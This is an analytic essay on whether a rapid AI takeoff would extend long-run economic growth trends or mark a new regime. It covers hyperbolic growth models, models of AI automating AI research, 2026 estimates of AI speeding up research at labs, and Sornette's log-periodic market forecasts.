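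To test the model, Roodman fitted it to the data up to each date and checked how well it predicted output at the next date. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. If the model were right, the chance of getting three results in a row above the 90th percentile somewhere in his 14 comparisons would be about 1 per cent. Roodman concluded that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past.

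All four figures since 1990 were low compared with the model's predictions. The trend line implies growth of 6.4 per cent a year in 2019, but output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7 per cent a year. One law with random shocks therefore fits the long rise in output well, but it underestimates growth in the Industrial Revolution and overestimates recent growth.

Roodman also showed that ordinary economic models can produce this kind of growth. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to four. Investment is then four times as large, so each input grows from two units to six and output is multiplied by nine. In the next generation it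 is multiplied by 49.

In Robert Solow's growth model, this doesn't happen, because technology improves at a fixed rate however much the economy produces. Roodman's version is more realistic in one respect, since richer societies do spend more on research. But it also assumes that richer societies invest in having more people, which most of them no longer do.

### What the ancient data can support

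Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming to the twentieth century. Growth certainly accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition from slow to fast growth would explain that at least as well as a proportional relationship would.

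Most of the early figures are too unreliable to show whether one law held all along. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. The best-supported datasets, some of them archaeological, were at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel also thought Kremer's model exaggerated the role of innovation in early growth, and found that the model might not predict hyperbolic growth at all if one of its key parameters were estimated from more recent data.

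Different long-run series also tend to share the same sources. In *Estimating World GDP* (1998), DeLong took population figures from Kremer and, in one version, inferred income per person before 1820 from population growth. The historian Angus Maddison's estimates for years before 1500 draw heavily on a 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Kremer used the same book. A hyperbola that fits all of these series would therefore be weaker evidence than one that fits several independent series.

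Paul Christiano, who argues for a continuous takeoff, accepted in a reply to Garfinkel that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 might be useless for measuring acceleration, because a modest error in the population estimate for AD 1 could change the result.

Whether growth appears to accelerate before 1500 is sensitive to the population estimate for AD 1. Kremer's figures give a world population of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. The average doubling time falls from about 1,850 years in the first period to about 1,130 in the second, which looks like acceleration. But if the population in AD 1 was really one and a half times as large, or 255 million, the doubling time rises from about 1,670 years to about 2,040, which means growth slowed down.

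Christiano didn't think that losing these data helped the rival theory much. He argued that a history of three exponential eras needs more free parameters than a noisy hyperbola like Roodman's, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. But he thought it fitted terribly after 1500, where the data are most reliable. He also suspected that people take the three eras seriously mainly because they have always heard of an agricultural and an industrial revolution. That tradition is no more rigorous than the population figures Garfinkel rejected.

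Some of the archaeological series show sudden changes in growth. But Christiano noted that the changes come at different times in different series, and that random growth around a continuous trend often produces curves that look like two exponentials joined.

Another participant in the discussion found abrupt change more plausible because there are concrete stories about its causes, such as particular inventions, while explanations of continuous growth tend to rely on abstractions like "knowledge". Industries also seem to take off, level off and then decline. Christiano replied that many such stories added together would produce continuous growth, and that productivity in semiconductors, farming and manufacturing has improved fairly steadily for decades.

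He made an exception for the beginning of farming. If total food is what people find plus what they farm, growth could change abruptly once the farmed part becomes large. He also agreed that continuous acceleration would be a much less convincing theory if there had been no growth at all before farming.

The reply is strongest on the period since 1500. It is weaker as a defence of one law for all of history because, in Christiano's argument, the choice of growth pattern for earlier millennia depends largely on prior beliefs about which kind is more natural.

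### Hanson's three eras

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the foom debate, developed the best-known alternative. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), he found that three eras of exponential growth (hunting, farming and industry) could fit two million years of estimated world output. The economy doubled about every 225,000 years under hunting and about every 900 years under farming. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* estimates that it has doubled about every 15 years under industry.

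During a change of era, growth speeds up and can resemble a hyperbola. Suppose total output is the sum of a farming sector that doubles every 900 years and an industrial sector that doubles every 15 years. Industry's share of output would take about 200 years to rise from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, and growth would accelerate throughout. After that, growth would settle at the industrial rate.

The real transition seems to have been slower. Hanson concluded that the change to farming was sharp because farming largely replaced hunting, but that the Industrial Revolution was smoother because industry and farming supported each other. In the later essay, he even suggested that this transition was unfinished and that the doubling time was slowly approaching six years. Recent growth shows no sign of this, since the latest doubling in Roodman's data took 19 years. Hanson's eras, like Roodman's curve,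 imply faster growth than the world has had.

Each era multiplied output by a few hundred and grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. If output rises 300-fold for every hundredfold increase in the growth rate, the steps lie along a hyperbola with b of about 0.8. So the two theories can agree on the broad outline of history but disagree about what happens between the steps. Three eras are too few to show that the spacing is regular, and Hanson says only that they "weakly" suggest another, faster era within a century.

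AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for abrupt steps by applying Christiano's test of a slow takeoff to the past. The researchers searched estimates of world output for any doubling that took n years when no earlier doubling had taken 4n years or less. A smooth hyperbola would produce such a case only if b were above 2, and the exponents fitted to population or output are far lower.

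There is one apparent case and one probable case of output doubling without having first doubled within a period four times as long. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, roughly when farming began, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. Output doubled again in the 300 years after 1300, but an earlier doubling was fast enough to rule this out as a precedent.

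The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, and by Christiano's definition it was a slow takeoff. This agrees with Hanson's view that it was the smoother of the two transitions, and with Christiano's exception for farming. But AI Impacts relied mostly on DeLong's output series, whose population figures come from Kremer, and both cases fall within the period whose figures Garfinkel traced to a single paragraph. The evidence for an abrupt break is therefore weakest for the period when the break seems to have happened.

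### The break around 1960

Better data show that growth stopped following the hyperbola in the twentieth century. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968, according to Roodman, and has since fallen by more than half. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) reports that the UN expects population itself to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

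For most of history, higher output led to more people. In the twentieth century, people in more and more countries used higher incomes to live better and had fewer children. This broke the link in Kremer's loop between better technology and more inventors. Machines did much of the work that extra people would have done, but they didn't invent new technology.

Kremer suggests how acceleration itself could have caused the break. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person rises above subsistence. If people with high incomes choose to have fewer children, population growth eventually falls, ending the hyperbolic growth.

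Hyperbolic population growth would soon have reached a biological limit anyway. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that population could not double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility. Von Foerster's formula required a doubling time of 20 years by about 1987 and 10 years by about 2007.

Cohen's criticism in Gibbs was that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the formula, but the 1960 paper also called for a "peoplo-stat", a way to control population by reducing the average family to slightly more than two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster and his co-authors never believed in the doomsday date and expected some such control to prevent it.

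World output slowed less than population did, partly because poorer countries such as China were catching up with richer ones. Roodman thinks the slowdown could be only a century-long pause, since earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. The data don't rule this out, but allowing such long pauses makes the theory of a single law harder to test, because it can then fit almost any growth rate in a human lifetime.

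### A late point or a new regime

If one law has governed growth since farming began, a takeoff would be a late point on the same curve, and several decades of accelerating growth would come before it. On a hyperbola with Roodman's exponent, the doubling time takes about 46 years to fall from 15 years to one month.

If history consists of separate eras, the takeoff would be a change of regime. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expected such a change within a century or so. He expected the transition to take no more than five years, after which the economy would double every month or faster. Output figures from the industrial era would reveal little about when this would happen, because industrial growth would stay close to its own exponential trend until the new sector became large. The new sector would provide better evidence, since it could be growing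 very fast while still a tiny part of the economy.

The old acceleration stopped around 1960, which complicates the first view. A takeoff now could not simply continue that acceleration. Something would have to restart it, perhaps AI systems that turn higher output into more researchers. The new curve might have the same exponent as the old one, but the growing population would no longer be human.

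## Is AI that improves AI a new mechanism?

People did almost all the research behind past progress in AI, but AI systems might do most of the research behind a takeoff. If that change creates an amplifying mechanism that was not fully active before, the takeoff meets the mechanistic criterion for a dragon king. Whether it does depends on how strong the feedback from AI to AI research already was and how strong it could become.

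### A model of research by people and machines

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of growth in which new ideas get harder to find. Ord describes how researchers have since applied it to AI. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power, or compute. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

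Suppose, for illustration, that λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 52 per cent. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A lowers its percentage growth rate by 24 per cent. A fixed team therefore has a feedback exponent b of −β, and A grows more slowly than exponentially. Growth stays exponential only if the number of researchers keeps rising. If that number rises at a steady percentage rate, A grows at λ/β times that rate.

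Now suppose that AI does all the research. Labour is then the compute available for research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^(1+b), where k = δC^λ and

b = λ − β.

In the example, b is 0.2. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the amount of AI labour, which speeds up progress by 52 per cent. Ideas also become harder to find, which offsets part of this gain, so the growth rate rises by only 15 per cent. Each doubling therefore takes about 87 per cent as long as the last, and the curve is a hyperbola.

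Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in AI labour, not in intelligence, because each AI researcher gets cheaper to run without getting smarter. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also do research that makes their successors more intelligent.

Published values of r are easy to misread because researchers use the letter for two different quantities. Ord's r is 1 + b, or 1 + λ − β. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use r for λ/β, the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles. In the example, Ord's r is 1.2 and Eth and Davidson's is 1.5. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either one shows whether growth is hyperbolic. But mistaking Eth and Davidson's 1.5 for Ord's r would give a b of 0.5 instead of 0.2.

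### Does research need more compute?

If research effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, Eth and Davidson's ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Genewein and colleagues report that the efficiency of AI algorithms has been rising about threefold a year, or sixfold by a newer estimate, and that the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. If research effort grew as fast as that compute, the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.3, so it is unclear whether growth would be hyperbolic.

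The result depends heavily on what counts as effort. If effort includes only people, and their number has grown by half each year, even the threefold estimate gives a ratio of 2.7, well above the threshold.

The main objection to the model is that AI research needs compute for experiments as well as researchers to design them. In the past, both increased together. If AI suddenly supplied a huge number of researchers but compute stayed fixed, the new researchers would have to wait for experiments.

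In the example, suppose that labour and experimental compute each have an exponent of 0.3. While both grew at the same rate, progress looked as if it came from a single input with an exponent of 0.6. But if AI takes over the labour and compute stays fixed, b = 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and growth is no longer hyperbolic. In the extreme case, where extra labour is useless without extra compute, b falls to −0.4, the same as for a fixed team of people.

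One reply is that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If doubling A allows twice as many useful experiments, A raises both inputs and b returns to 0.2. This is plausible when researchers can learn from small models. It is much less plausible when they have to test an idea on a model as large as the best ones, because developers tend to use efficiency gains to make those models more capable.

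Compute is also unlikely to stay fixed. Suppose b is −0.1, as in the bottleneck case, but compute keeps growing at a steady rate. Efficiency then eventually grows six times as fast as compute. When people did the research and their number grew as fast as compute, efficiency grew only 1.5 times as fast as compute. Automating research would therefore make efficiency grow four times as fast as before. The compute bottleneck would make the curve settle into a new exponential instead of a hyperbola, but the takeoff could still be dramatic.

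### A smooth change in the law of growth

AI won't take over research in one day. Ord mentions that the model can include both human and AI labour, with the AI share rising over time. Let H be the amount of human labour, so that L = H + CA, and let s be the AI share of the total. The exponent now changes along the way. It measures how the growth rate responds to a small rise in A, and differentiating the equation gives

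b = λs − β.

When people do all the research, b is −β. As AI takes over, b rises smoothly to λ − β, passing through zero when AI's share of the research, s, reaches β/λ, which is two-thirds in the example. The table shows what happens if human labour and compute both stay fixed, again with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4.

| AI labour compared with human labour | AI share of research | Exponent b | Growth rate compared with first row |
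|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times | 9% | −0.35 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 times | 33% | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| 2 times | 67% | 0 | 0.55 |
| 10 times | 91% | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| 100 times | 99% | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | 0.20 | 1.50 |

Growth is slowest when the exponent passes zero. Extending the earlier trend would predict a continued slowdown just as progress is about to speed up without limit. Real developers keep adding staff and chips, which would probably hide the dip, but the exponent would still change.

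This is the best argument that a continuous takeoff could be a dragon king. Capability and its growth rate both change continuously, but a process that would have petered out becomes one that explodes. Sornette describes many complex systems that change in kind as a "control" parameter varies smoothly, and he thinks dragon kings often come from these transitions. Here the control parameter is the share of research done by AI. He warns that people tend to extrapolate the old behaviour through such a transition, but also that it is a mistake to treat the new regime as unrelated to the old one.

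### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky made a similar point about thresholds in his dialogue with Christiano, who had argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a nuclear pile behaves very differently with a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 than with one of 1.001. After 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 leaves about 0.005% of the original neutrons, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies them by about 22,000.

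Yudkowsky accepted that a mediocre self-improver might come first, but thought its lead might be only a month or an hour. He compared this with human history, in which people took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI. That is a long time for a civilisation but a very short one for evolution.

However, the contrast between the two piles depends on the number of generations. After ten generations, a pile with a factor of 0.999 has 99 per cent of its original neutrons, and one with a factor of 1.001 has 101 per cent. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second, so a pile gets through 10,000 of them quickly. If a new generation of AI takes six months, 10,000 generations take 5,000 years, so a tiny step across the threshold would make no practical difference for a very long time.

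The same is true of the exponent b. Under the growth equation, the blow-up date is 1/(bg) years away, where g is the current growth rate. If efficiency triples every year and b is 0.01, the blow-up date is 91 years away, and for decades the curve would be hard to tell from an exponential. If b is 0.2 at the same growth rate, the blow-up date is 4.6 years away. The practical effect depends on how far the exponent rises above zero and how quickly it gets there.

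The first nuclear reactor ran with a factor of 1.0006, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*. At that rate, the number of neutrons doubles about every 1,155 generations, which gave Enrico Fermi's team time to react. In the essay's hypothetical, some unknown effect raises the factor to 1.02 as the reaction intensifies. The neutrons then double every 35 generations, too fast for anyone to shut the pile down.

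That imagined accident is a closer analogue of a hyperbolic takeoff than a pile with a fixed factor, because the reaction strengthens its own feedback. Fermi's actual pile shows that a process can cross a threshold slowly and safely when people understand its mechanism and control its strength. It gives less reason to expect a safe crossing when nobody has measured the mechanism's strength well.

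### Is the feedback really new?

The best argument for calling the takeoff a trend is that a similar feedback loop existed long before AI. In Kremer's account of history, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output further, until richer families began to have fewer children. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AI labour could restore this loop. A company can spend its revenue on chips that run more AI workers, and if those workers can do research, higher output again leads to more researchers.

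On this view, the last 60 years are the exception, because labour was the one major input that the economy couldn't produce more of by investing. AI would remove that limit. This would look like a new mechanism to a forecaster who had studied only the period since 1960, but one who had studied the last 10,000 years might see an old mechanism returning.

But the resemblance is only partial. The old loop needed farms, homes and about 20 years to raise each new worker. The restored loop would need chip factories and power stations, which are faster to build but still take years. The loop in the research model can run even if the stock of chips stays fixed, because better software gets more research out of the chips developers already have. Nothing in the older history worked that way, because people could not double the number of human researchers by making each brain run twice as efficiently.

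Another argument for a trend is that AI has helped to improve AI for years. Ord's examples include an AI system that in 2016 found better methods for training neural networks and another that in 2022 found a more efficient way to multiply matrices. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky asked whether an older kind of AI that laid out a faster chip would count as AI speeding up AI research. Christiano answered that it would count only if it doubled the speed of the whole field.

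Christiano's standard is useful here because the mechanistic criterion also concerns strength. As with the runaway physics papers, the feedback may have been present all along and become strong only later. A few early examples of AI helping AI research therefore don't show that a takeoff would be a trend. It would be a trend if the feedback had been about equally strong throughout, but the research model implies that it wasn't. In the example, the feedback from AI labour adds only 0.006 to the exponent when AI does 1 per cent of the work, compared with 0.6 when AI does all of it.

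### Faster than exponential without a blow-up

So far the model has allowed only two kinds of growth when b is zero or more, exponential and hyperbolic. In his August 2026 paper, Ord shows that this is partly a result of assuming that the speed of progress is a power of A. In the more general case,

dA/dt = f(A),

where f can be any function that stays positive. Growing from A to A + dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity from a starting level A₀ is

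t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

The curve has a blow-up date if this integral is finite. Otherwise, A is finite at every date, though it may still grow faster than any exponential.

Ord's main example is f(A) = A log A. The growth rate is then the logarithm of A, so it keeps rising, but it doubles only when A is squared. Suppose A starts at 10 and takes a year to reach 100. It reaches 10,000 after two years, 100 million after three, and 10^16 after four. This growth is doubly exponential, and A never becomes infinite in a finite time.

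The formula could apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, because they learn a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred it to a hyperbola for a similar reason, and also because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks this case is narrow by itself, since duplicated work or ideas getting harder to find could easily make growth slower than the formula predicts. Raising log A to any power above 1 makes the curve reach infinity in a finite time.

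The range of such cases becomes much wider once the model includes generations. AI systems don't improve continuously. Developers have to design and train a new system before it can help with the next one, and Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If every generation takes the same time, the equation becomes

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n)),

where n counts generations. A can't reach infinity in a fixed number of finite steps, however quickly f grows.

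If f(A) = A², growth in continuous time follows a hyperbola with b = 1. Starting from A = 1, the continuous curve reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each generation takes that long, A has reached only 2 by then, and the next four generations bring it to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is still explosive, but A never reaches infinity in finite time.

To get one, the generations themselves have to become shorter. Ord proves that, in a model with separate generations, A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

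- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.
- A grows without limit as the number of generations increases.

A blow-up date requires the generation times to have a finite sum, and they may not, even if they approach zero. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. A million generations take only about 14 years, but the total grows without limit, so there is no blow-up date. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total is about 101 years. If each generation takes half as long as the last, the total is two years.

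The amount of progress in each generation has surprisingly little effect on whether A blows up. A never blows up if the nth generation takes 1/n units of time, even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. But it does blow up with generation times of 1/n^1.01, even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to A. Ord concludes that a blow-up depends mainly on shortening the feedback loop, so forecasters should not rely on doubling times alone. Doubling times can shrink towards zero because each generation brings a bigger improvement, even if the generations don't get any shorter.

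Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that is a small part of what makes AI better at research. Improving the way developers train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten all these times considerably, but each probably has a minimum.

He suggests that an intelligence explosion might therefore pass through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, generations become shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again but at a much higher rate, and later levels off as AI approaches some limit on its capability.

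Ord mentions generations that each take 10 per cent less time than the last. Suppose the first takes a year, none takes less than two weeks, and each doubles A. A then follows a hyperbola with b of about 0.15 and a blow-up date ten years after the start, until the generation time reaches two weeks. This happens after 31 doublings, about 4.6 months before the blow-up date. By then A is about two billion times its starting value, and it keeps doubling every two weeks.

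A hyperbola could therefore describe nearly all of the acceleration and still be only a transition between two exponentials. That pattern resembles Hanson's history of separate eras more than a single law of growth. It would also be a concrete example of Sornette's mechanism, because the rapid acceleration would have its own cause, the shortening of generations, which would be largely absent before and after.

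### Measuring the exponent

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes a test that companies could run on their own records. A company would plot the logarithm of the speed of improvement against the logarithm of capability. The slope is 1 + b, and a slope above 1 would point to a runaway process. The paper presents the slope as a way to rule out a runaway as well as to detect one.

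Ruling out an explosion is much harder, because the slope must stay at or below 1 at every future level of capability. In the example with mixed labour, a company that ran the test when AI did a third of the research would find a slope of 0.8. It might conclude that an explosion was impossible, although the slope would later rise to 1.2. Ord warns against this inference. He treats a slope above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and recommends watching how the slope changes and how far generation times could fall.

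The slope also depends on how capability is measured. Researchers often report the strength of chess programs as an Elo rating, which is based on the logarithm of the odds of winning, so progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in the odds. The slope for AI capability can likewise be above 1 on one reasonable scale and below 1 on another. Nobody can observe in advance whether the curve has a blow-up date, but this depends less on the choice of scale, because if a quantity reaches infinity, so does its logarithm.

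Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. Unlike intelligence, generation time is already measured in units that everyone agrees on.

### Is AI speeding up AI research now?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Google DeepMind said in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had climbed steadily, and it attributed one model's unusually high score to extra compute and investment.

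In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, instead called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The feedback may have strengthened since October, or he may have been using the term more broadly. The October finding is better evidence because it rests on a measured trend.

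The effect appears to be larger at Anthropic, where METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the investigation took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The investigators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, though they thought that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

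Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. This is 80 per cent of a twofold speed-up on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The result surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent. They all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

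Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold rise in overall progress is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. If λ is 0.6, that rise takes 2.4 times as much research labour. Direct estimates of how much AI helps programmers vary widely. In August, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland and colleagues belong to, cited a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's own staff gave estimates that averaged four times.

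None of these figures shows that growth has become hyperbolic. AI could make research permanently 1.7 times as fast without speeding it up any further, which would steepen the curve without changing its exponent. A one-off gain can still be dangerous. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of ordinary progress each year.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automated AI research as a plausible cause. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's estimate of the current speed doesn't establish whether the acceleration will compound.

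In the research model, the speed-up gives a rough estimate of how far the feedback has developed. If λ = 0.6, a speed-up of 1.7 implies that AI does about 59 per cent of the research labour at Anthropic, a little less than the two-thirds at which the exponent would pass zero in the example. METR's estimate of 1.4 across all developers implies a share of just over a third, if AI again caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. Both shares depend on an assumed value of λ, so they can't show how close the real threshold is.

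How fast AI's share of research is changing may be more informative. Lifland and colleagues also made a forecast that assumed AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026. Under the same model, AI's share of research would have risen from 26 to 59 per cent in about six months. In that case, the feedback would have been weak during almost all of the progress on which forecasters have based their trends.

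## How well have dragon kings been predicted elsewhere?

If a takeoff had its own mechanism, forecasters could not simply extend the old trend, but they might have better evidence to use. Sornette argues that the mechanism behind a dragon king leaves traces as it builds up, and that these can show roughly when the run-up will end. He and his colleagues have tried making predictions this way for rocket pressure tanks and financial markets.

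### The log-periodic model

Most of the forecasts use the log-periodic power law model. It combines a curve that steepens towards a date t*, much as a hyperbola does, with oscillations that speed up as t* approaches. For a price P at time t,

ln P = A + B(t* − t)^m [1 + C cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ)]

Researchers fit all seven parameters to past prices. Brée and Joseph (2010), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, explain what each one means and which values earlier studies accepted as signs of a coming crash:

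| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t* | Date on which the run-up is most likely to end |
| A | Logarithm of the price at t* |
| B | How far the logarithm of the price is from A one unit of time before t*, ignoring oscillations (negative in a bubble) |
| m | How sharply growth steepens (accepted range 0.15 to 0.51) |
| C | Size of the oscillations relative to the trend |
| ω | Frequency of the oscillations (accepted range 4.8 to 7.9) |
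| φ | Where the oscillations are in their cycle |

With m = 1/3 and no oscillations, the growth rate of the price is proportional to (t* − t)^(−2/3), so it quadruples each time the time left before t* falls to an eighth of its earlier value. The growth rate becomes infinite at t*, but the price stays finite.

The oscillations are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time left. With ω = 6.36, the middle of the accepted range, each takes about 37 per cent as long as the one before. If one crest comes 270 days before t*, the next three come 100, 37 and 14 days before it. A forecaster who has seen the first three crests, with gaps of 170 and 63 days, can calculate that t* will come 37 days after the third. Real prices are noisy, so the crests are much harder to locate.

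*Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (Yan, Woodard and Sornette, 2010) attributes the pattern to two kinds of investor. Trend followers copy one another and push the price up faster and faster, while value investors sell when the price seems too high. Both react with a delay, which makes the price swing. The more traders copy one another, the more likely a crash becomes, and in the theory the price has to rise faster to compensate investors for that risk. A crash is most likely at t*, but it may come earlier or not at all.

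Researchers turn this into a window of dates by cutting the price history into many overlapping periods and fitting the formula to each. They discard fits with unacceptable parameters, and often also fit the formula to artificial price histories with similar noise. If the middle 60 per cent of the resulting end dates fall between 17 and 27 July, the researchers give the run-up a 60 per cent chance of ending in that window.

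### Pressure tanks for rockets

Some rockets carry pressure tanks made of layered carbon composites. In the tests Sornette describes, the load on a tank rises steadily while instruments record the bursts of sound from small cracks. Existing damage makes further damage more likely, so the energy of the bursts accelerates, though unevenly. Sornette shows four examples in which the model fits this acceleration well. He reported in 2009 that Europe's aerospace industry routinely used the method to check composite structures.

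He doesn't say how often the predictions were right, so the best evidence for their accuracy is that engineers chose to use them. The conditions are also unusually favourable for prediction. Engineers control the load, know that the tank will break if they keep raising it, and can apply what they learn from one tank to the next, whereas nobody can repeat the same stock market bubble.

### Published market forecasts

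In January 1999, Johansen and Sornette predicted that Japan's Nikkei index would rise by 50 per cent by the end of the year. Other forecasters expected it to keep falling, but it rose by more than 49 per cent. Johansen and Sornette made this impressive forecast by extrapolating an "antibubble", a pattern they look for in the weak market after a peak, so it didn't date the end of a bubble. In 2002, Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou extrapolated another antibubble and wrongly predicted that US shares would follow a downward path.

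The economists Thomas Lux and Barkley Rosser used this failure to argue that the group could not forecast crashes. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2009), in *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market bubbles*, replied that the end of a bubble is easier to predict than the course of an antibubble. They compared this to predicting a birth from the development of a foetus, which is easier than predicting when that person will die in old age. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that neither the American failure nor the Japanese success is evidence of how well the group can forecast crashes.

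In September 2007, Sornette and Zhou concluded that a bubble in Chinese shares would end in early 2008. Sornette presented this forecast in October to hedge-fund managers, who told him that the Chinese government would prevent any turmoil until after the Beijing Olympics in August 2008. An index of Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong peaked on 2 November 2007 and then fell 25 per cent in less than three weeks. Sornette was right about the bubble, but the peak came about two months before the forecast period.

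In June 2008, Sornette's group diagnosed a bubble in oil, and the price peaked on 3 July. His account includes no predicted date range for the peak, so this is better evidence that the group could recognise a bubble than that it could predict when it would end.

The forecast for Shanghai was much more precise. On 10 July 2009, the group gave the bubble a 60 per cent chance of ending between 17 and 27 July, and an 80 per cent chance of ending between 10 July and 10 August. The wider window was the full range of end dates from just ten fits. The main Shanghai index peaked on 4 August, inside the wider window but eight days after the narrower one, and fell by 22 per cent that month. An unpublished update gave an 80 per cent chance of an end between 19 July and 3 August, one day before the peak.

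One miss of a 60 per cent window proves little, because such windows should miss two times in five. A bigger problem is that Sornette chose which forecasts to describe, and nobody can work out a success rate without knowing how many others the group made. Brée and Joseph cite a 1999 paper by Laurent Laloux and colleagues that reported two crash predictions published in advance, one right and one wrong.

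### Sealed forecasts

Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, point out that researchers can always find some theory to explain an event that has already happened, so a correct prediction is stronger evidence. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) launched *The Financial Bubble Experiment* to provide such evidence at the Financial Crisis Observatory, their research group at ETH Zurich. They wrote forecasts, published a digital fingerprint of each one and revealed the text about six months later. If they had changed the text, it would no longer have matched its fingerprint. They also promised to reveal every forecast, including the failures.

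The first round covered four assets:

| Asset | Window with a stated 60 per cent chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | A rapid rise turned into a plateau |
| Euro corporate bonds | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | Growth had already slowed in August or September |
| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | The price fell 13 per cent in 68 days, starting within the window |
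| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | The price fell 12 per cent, then rose steeply again |

The group counted Brazil and gold as successes, but acknowledged that it would have been better to define success in advance. In Brazil, the largest fall came about two weeks after even the 90 per cent window closed. The group counted Brazil as a success because of other signs of change within the window, such as a drop in the share of days on which prices rose. For gold, the 90 per cent window lasted nearly 11 months. The group had not yet worked out how often forecasts like these would succeed by chance.

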